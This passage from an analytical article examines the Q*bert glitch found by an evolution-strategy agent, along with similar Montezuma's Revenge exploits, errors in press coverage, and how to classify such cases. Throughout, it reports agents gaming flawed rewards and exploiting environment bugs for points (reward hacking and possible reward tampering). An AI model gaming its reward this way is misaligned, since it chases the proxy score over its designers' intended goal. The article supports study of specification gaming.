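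The February paper on Q*bert made no such comparison with the original, although Ecoffet and colleagues don't say how they made theirs. The second fault they describe also looks a lot like the end-of-round glitch. According to Atariboy, the Freiburg agent finished its first pyramid on its last life, and then the game failed to advance. If nobody had later reproduced the glitch on a console, it would have been reasonable to suspect a fault in ALE.

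The same team treated another odd behaviour as ordinary learning. Their agent sacrificed lives to get past hazards or to return to a room's entrance more quickly, because losing a life carried no penalty. This resembles the February account of the baiting loop, except that here the lives did run out. The agent often reached the treasure room with none left, which is how it encountered the fault.

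Mhammedi and Cohan found a previously undocumented bug in Montezuma's Revenge and published it frame by frame. When the character jumps off a rope and touches a platform where a skull patrols, the game takes the key he is carrying and awards points. The key in the first room reappears after a while, so the agent can fetch it and repeat this forever. Their search method favours the players with the most points, so the loop would have kept the search on one level.

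Mhammedi and Cohan stopped this with a check that runs after every reward. It compares part of the screen with stored pictures of the room, then looks for the sudden movement of the rope jump in the last four frames. If both are present, the software treats the player as dead and replaces that player with a copy of a more successful one. The published frames make the bug easy for others to recognise, but Mhammedi and Cohan report no test on a console and no examination of the game's code. Like the Freiburg team, they judged it a bug by what happened on the screen.

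Mhammedi and Cohan reached the opposite verdict on another use of the same key. Some of their best players wait near the first room for it to reappear instead of travelling to distant rooms for other keys. The researchers call this "a feature of the game, not a bug", because some levels require the key more than once and a player sometimes has to wait for it. This defence doesn't apply to either Q*bert behaviour, because no player ever needs to stay on a finished pyramid or jump into empty space.

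*Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (Maniar and Banatt, 2026) describes a stricter procedure used at the game company Riot Games. A language model plays a game and records the expected and actual behaviour whenever something looks wrong. A second language model checks each report against the game's source code, a list of bugs the researchers had planted and a log of the play. It can mark a report "inconclusive", and it excludes failures caused only by the first model's software tools.

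Four models submitted 233 reports in these tests. The judge rejected 11 and left two undecided. It doesn't replay the game, so it would miss anything that doesn't show up in the log or the code. But unlike anyone studying Q*bert, it has the source code and a list of bugs that are certain to be faults because the researchers planted them. A full disassembly of Hampton's cartridge could partly replace the source code, but nothing could replace the list of planted bugs.

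Maniar and Banatt also divide their planted bugs into 37 functional bugs, which break the game's mechanics or progress, and 11 design concerns, such as poor balance or misleading directions. The end-of-round glitch would be a functional bug. The baiting loop would be one too if the game fails to count a death. But if Hampton deliberately let the player make the jump without losing a life, the unlimited points would be a design concern.

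### Does the distinction matter?

One could object that Canonical ES, the program that found the two behaviours, does not distinguish a bug from a strategy. Both behaviours consist of permitted joystick moves and raise the score, which is all the program optimises.

The Freiburg team's results in other games support the objection. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that their agents pursued high rewards "sometimes even at the cost of the main game objective", and their examples from Space Invaders and Alien don't involve bugs. Fixing every bug in the games would still leave agents that score well in ways the designers didn't intend.

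This describes training correctly, but researchers who want to prevent a behaviour also need to know how it works, and the remedy for the baiting loop depends on which of the two accounts is right. If Q*bert loses a life with each jump, they could end every training episode at the first lost life or subtract points for it. If the game never registers the loss, neither measure would have any effect. They would have to detect the fall on the screen, as Mhammedi and Cohan did with the rope jump, or count the points for Coily only when Q*bert had used a disc.

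The location of a fault matters in the same way. An update can fix a bug in the emulator, but an accurate emulator will still reproduce a bug in the cartridge. To limit the effect of the end-of-round glitch, the research software could stop counting points once a finished pyramid has stayed on the screen longer than the normal bonus takes.

Rewarding completed rounds instead of points would discourage both behaviours, whatever they are called, since neither completes any further rounds. But someone would have to write a new reward for Q*bert and for every other game with a similar problem, while the score is already available in all of them.

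The distinction also affects which points count towards a published score. In *Go-Explore* (2019), an earlier paper by Ecoffet's team, the best sequence of moves exploited the treasure-room bug in 51 of the 57 runs that solved the first level of Montezuma's Revenge. The team removed those sequences before training its final players so that the bug would not inflate their scores. Mhammedi and Cohan also discard any test game with 30 or more consecutive rewards of exactly 1,000 points, a pattern produced by the same bug, but they keep the points their players earn by waiting for the key.

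Applying this rule to the Freiburg experiment would exclude the eight glitch episodes and lower the best network's average from 263,242 to probably a few thousand. The best Canonical ES network for Q*bert would then be the one that averaged 16,673. Its score is about 1.3 times the 12,775 scored by the best network trained with OpenAI's method, whereas the original result was about 20 times as high. Nobody can do the same calculation for the baiting loop, because the authors don't say which network played it or how many points it earned.

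A Q*bert score in Ecoffet and colleagues' paper is hard to interpret without this information. Their method first searches for good sequences of moves, with no random changes to its actions, and this search averaged 999,975 points on Q*bert over five runs. That is 25 points, or one cube, short of a million. If the counter returns to zero at a million and all scores are multiples of 25, all five runs must have stopped at the highest possible score. At least four other games in the same table have scores within 100 points of a million, so the counter's limit probably explains the Q*bert score.

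Ecoffet and colleagues don't say how the search earned its points in Q*bert. At 3,625 points a round, it would have needed about 276 rounds to reach its score. Their episodes could last 400,000 frames, or nearly two hours, which allows about 24 seconds for each round. Either skilled play or the glitch could therefore explain the score.

In the same table, the best Q*bert average among 23 other programs and variants, all tested with sticky actions, is 26,172. That is less than a tenth of what Ape-X, QR-DQN and Agent57 each scored without sticky actions. The higher scores may have depended on exact timing, as would be expected if they came from a glitch. But the table mostly compares different programs, and randomly repeated actions also make ordinary play harder, so the gap can't show how much of those scores came from a bug.

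## How the episode has been reported and cited

Chrabaszcz and colleagues posted their paper online on 24 February 2018, according to Inverse's *A.I. Uses Evolutionary Algorithm to Find Previously Unknown Video Game Hack*, and the general press was covering it by the 28th. Reporters therefore worked from the February version, months before the researchers changed their account of the baiting loop or mentioned a real console.

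### The first week

Leswing, who covered the story for Business Insider, found the paper through a tweet by Miles Brundage. CinemaBlend's *An AI Has Discovered A Never Before Found Q-Bert Glitch* based its account on a series of Brundage's tweets. O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2018), a list of recommended reading, credited Brendan Dolan-Gavitt for the link, and MIT Technology Review's *AI can beat us at games* (2018) summarised a report in New Scientist.

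Those two pieces and Leswing's are all dated 28 February. LS650 posted The Verge's article on AtariAge the same day, and by 1 March Slashdot readers were discussing a long excerpt from it. GameRevolution cited the BBC's article and repeated, almost word for word, its line that no human player had uncovered the tricks. Several of these pieces drew on tweets or on each other, so their agreement on a detail is weak evidence that the detail is correct.

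### What the articles got wrong

The table compares the main errors with the February paper. One error, from the business news site CIO Dive, is about the whole experiment rather than Q*bert.

| Claim | Outlet | February paper |
|---|---|---|
| The team used "an updated version of the game" | BBC | The team used the Atari games in Gym |
| The team used "desktop ports" | The Verge, in the excerpt on Slashdot | The same |
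| No human had found the trick | BBC, Leswing, Alphr, GameRevolution | Nothing about human players |
| The points were "unlimited", "infinite" or "near infinite" | Leswing, CinemaBlend, The Verge | Close to 1 million within the time limit |
| The agent got rid of the enemy and then found the glitch | CinemaBlend | Two separate solutions |
| The program kept "tempting Q*bert to commit suicide" | BBC | The agent controls Q*bert and baits the enemy |
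| Planned suicide let the agent progress through the game | MIT Technology Review | The agent stops trying to complete the level |
| The team beat reinforcement learning from a 2017 study | CIO Dive | The 2017 method was also an evolution strategy, and the results were mixed |

The first two errors matter most because a glitch in a rewritten game would have shown nothing about the 1983 cartridge. The BBC also said the supposed update was meant to make it easier for the program to try different strategies. Chrabaszcz and colleagues give no such reason. They write that they chose their eight games to represent different levels of difficulty.

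The 2600 game is correctly called a port, but it was made for a home console, not desktop computers. MIT Technology Review mistakenly called the game an "arcade classic", without mentioning that it was a port.

The claim that no human had found the glitch appeared in the press before the researchers made it. In February the researchers wrote only of "novel solutions" and "unprecedented high scores", and they didn't call the bug "previously unknown" until July. Alphr described the scores as an "all-time record for the title", although the paper compares the agent only with other programs. Players have recalled seeing the effect on real hardware, which casts doubt on the broadest version of the claim that no human had found the glitch.

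"Unlimited points" is an extrapolation, but it may be correct, since the researchers' remark about the time limit and ChildOfCv's explanation both support it. Leaving out the failures misleads readers more. The Verge's excerpt on Slashdot and O'Reilly's summary both follow the paper's wording up to the huge number of points, but stop just before the sentence about the 22 low scores. The BBC doesn't mention the failures either. Leswing and Silicon UK include the count, and CIO Dive notes that the results varied between runs.

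CinemaBlend merged the two behaviours into one story, in which the agent lured an enemy over the edge, hopped back and forth in the quiet that followed, and found infinite points "between both platforms". This version makes the baiting loop a step towards the glitch, although an agent in the loop never finishes the pyramid. The mix-up may have come partly from the recording of the glitch, in which Atariboy saw the agent jump off the pyramid three times before finishing it.

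CinemaBlend also reported, without evidence, a suggestion that the glitch was an Easter egg, a feature hidden on purpose. It also presented Davis's guess that the effect was not present in the arcade game as fact.

### Two entries in Krakovna's list

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, published a list of about 30 examples of specification gaming in April 2018 and invited others to add more. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of her spreadsheet hosted on someone else's site, has a separate entry for each Q*bert behaviour.

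The entry "Qbert - cliff", credited to Rohin Shah, describes an agent that baits an opponent into following it off a cliff and gains "enough points for an extra life". The entry "Qbert - million", credited to Sudhanshu Kasewa, is a quotation from the February paper. It begins "The agent discovers an in-game bug" and ends with the score close to a million. Like the press excerpts, it stops there and omits the failures.

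The copy includes an example from 2021, so it dates from at least two and a half years after the July version of the paper. Both entries still give the February account. Neither mentions the reproduction on a console, and the first describes the agent as buying back its life with points. Krakovna's format has room for such details, since an entry on Montezuma's Revenge, in which an agent makes a key reappear, adds that this "may be an intentional feature of the game rather than a bug".

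The omissions matter little for the list's purpose, because both behaviours earned a high score without achieving what the game's designers wanted, whichever version of the paper is right.

Kotaku covered the list in late 2018 and added a detail found in neither entry, that players had duplicated the glitch in tool-assisted speedruns. By its account, stepping on certain blocks before the level changes makes the ending repeat indefinitely and adds to the score each time. This is close to ChildOfCv's later idea of a bonus that never stops. However, Kotaku names no player or run, and a run on an emulator would not have answered the question that gsampson35's console test addressed.

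### A flawed score or a flawed game

Writers on AI safety mostly use the episode to show that a program will exploit any gap between the objective its designers stated and the one they intended. MIT Technology Review drew this lesson within days, calling the result a reminder that people may need to limit the strategies AI systems can use. The Q*bert case supports the basic point well, because the search ranked players by score alone.

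It is less clear what kind of gap it was, and researchers classify such cases in more than one way. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which Krakovna co-authored, presents 26 anecdotes about surprising results from machine learning. It divides reward hacking into two overlapping groups. In the first, the reward itself is flawed, and an agent can score well through valid but unwanted behaviour. In the second, the reward may be reasonable, but glitches or omissions in the environment let the agent bypass the challenge. The usual remedy is to revise the reward in the first group and repair the environment in the second.

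By these definitions, the end-of-round glitch is a case of an exploited environment, because points are a sensible reward in Q*bert as long as the round ends when it should, and a repaired cartridge would remove the problem. The classification of the baiting loop depends on which version of the Freiburg paper is right. The loop exposes a flawed reward if the agent trades lives for points, but a bug if the game fails to count a death. Dharna and colleagues call the boundary "necessarily fuzzy", and Q*bert is an example because rewarding completed rounds would make the glitch worthless without repairing the bug.

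The glitch is classified differently under an older pair of terms. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) defines *reward gaming* as exploiting a mistake in the reward function, and *reward tampering* as interfering with the process that computes the reward. To explain the distinction, Krakovna gave the Q*bert glitch as an example of tampering, because she counted faults in how a reward is implemented as tampering. Her example of gaming was an agent in a boat race that circles and hits the same targets without finishing. She added that there were no real examples yet of an agent gaining control of the channel that delivers its reward.

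Whether the glitch counts as "tampering" under the 2018 paper's definition depends on its cause. If ChildOfCv is right, Coily's position overwrites the countdown that should stop the bonus, so the agent's play has corrupted a variable that controls the points. That would be a smaller version of the paper's Super Mario World example, in which a player can run arbitrary code from inside the game and could in theory write a higher score directly. Even then, the game would be adding its ordinary bonus for too long, and the agent would not have changed the score directly. Nobody has confirmed ChildOfCv's explanation, so calling the case tampering in the paper's sense goes beyond the evidence.

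A single case also can't show how common such behaviour is. Krakovna has argued that a long list helps, because people shown one example tend to propose closing that particular loophole, while fifty examples suggest that this approach won't scale. This is a good argument about variety, but the list is weak evidence of frequency, because people submit the cases that surprised them and nobody records the runs in which nothing odd happened. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) makes a related criticism, describing the known cases as "largely catalogued observationally". It instead uses a small test world with a known gap between the reward and the real goal, so that researchers can measure how much a remedy helps.

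Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) had already studied the question by experiment in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained agents on nine deliberately flawed rewards in four settings and also measured the intended outcome. In five of the nine cases, a higher score on the flawed reward came with a worse result on the intended outcome, and in four of those the harm appeared suddenly as the agents became more capable. Results like these can support a claim about when reward hacking happens, which the Q*bert anecdote cannot.

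Pan and colleagues' review of earlier game-playing examples doesn't include Q*bert. It covers a hide-and-seek game and three Atari games in which Toromanoff and colleagues' agents looped to collect small, repeated rewards. Pan and colleagues did find a similar problem in their own work on the Atari game Riverraid, where they rewarded a plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Some agents earned a high reward by using a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game ran on. Pan and colleagues attribute the bug to the simulator, but they don't describe testing it on a console. Many players also thought the Q*bert glitch was a simulator fault until one of them tried it on his own machine.

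### Evolution as an inventor

The Verge took a more hopeful view, pointing out that the agent was not looking for exploits and suggesting that its success "could be read as a good omen" for evolutionary algorithms. Dharna and colleagues describe their paper as the sequel to a collection of surprising results from artificial life and digital evolution. That collection first appeared in 2018 and has an entry on Q*bert.

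The entry matches the July version of the Freiburg paper on the main points, but it doesn't mention the reproduction on a console or suggest a cause. It adds that episodes could last 100,000 frames, which confirms that the paper's 25,000 steps were decisions, not single frames.

The game's counter goes up to 99,999 and then rolls over, which happened many times during the glitch. This agrees with the Atari Compendium and makes its figure less likely to be a mistake. With that limit, a total near a million would roll the counter over nine times.

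However, the collection's entry wrongly lists the exploit as raising the best score from around 24,000 to nearly a million, when QR-DQN had already averaged more than half a million. The entry also compares the agent's scores in successful episodes with what seems to be an average for earlier programs.

The entry also says it is surprising that the original developers didn't know about the bug after decades of play, though it concedes that they made a different version. Knight's subheading is similar: "Even the game's creator isn't sure what is happening". Citing the developer's ignorance makes the discovery sound more impressive than it should, because Davis had no special knowledge of Hampton's program.

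The case is fairly weak evidence that evolution is inventive. It shows that selection by score can produce behaviour that the researchers did not expect and could not explain, but not that evolution is better at this than other methods. Geeks are Sexy reported that the bug seemed to have been found only because the program was not using reinforcement learning, but the high scores of several reinforcement-learning programs are evidence against this.

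### Learning programs as testers

A Slashdot reader asked whether the same technique could test ordinary software and find security holes, even though it would need a lot of computing. The Q*bert evidence is strongest for this use, because players reproduced the glitch on a console, which showed that the search had found a real fault in a 35-year-old commercial program.

Finding bugs this way took a lot of computation. The 24 Canonical ES training runs used 96,000 processor-hours in total, and Chrabaszcz and colleagues report bugs in only one game. They weren't looking for bugs, though, and may have missed some. A search that rewards points will also miss any bug that doesn't raise the score.

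*Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) suggests that learning agents should find more bugs than scripted ones because they learn from interacting with the game and so behave more like human players. The Q*bert case fits this reasoning poorly. Years of human play had produced, at most, a few unexplained sightings of the glitch, and the agent reached it through moves that looked random to the people watching. The agent may have been useful as a tester here because it didn't play like a person.

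The agent also didn't report the fault. The researchers noticed it because they watched the recording, but an automatic tester would need a rule for deciding when something has gone wrong. *Using Reinforcement Learning for Load Testing of Video Games* (2022) lists the kinds of fault that such rules detect: crashes, games in which the agent gets stuck and can't win, poor balance, invalid states, and problems with graphics or sound. The end-of-round glitch fits several of these, because the round doesn't end, the cubes keep blinking, and the game is probably in a state its programmer never intended.

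The category affects how easily automated testing can detect a bug. ICARUS, a testing system described in the same paper, detects crashes and stuck games automatically but needs some human help with faults in graphics and sound. A rule that flagged any game where no new pyramid appeared within, say, ten seconds of completing the old one would have caught the end-of-round glitch the first time it occurred, but would have missed the baiting loop, in which the pyramid stays unfinished. A looser rule that flagged any long stay on one pyramid would catch both, but it would also flag slow players.

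Someone would still have to confirm that the alarm pointed to a fault in the game. In their tests at Riot Games, Maniar and Banatt credited the playing agent with an "extra" bug if a report matched nothing on their list of planted bugs but the judge confirmed the fault. The Q*bert glitch would count as an extra bug, but without the source code of Hampton's cartridge, a judge following those rules might have to mark the report inconclusive.
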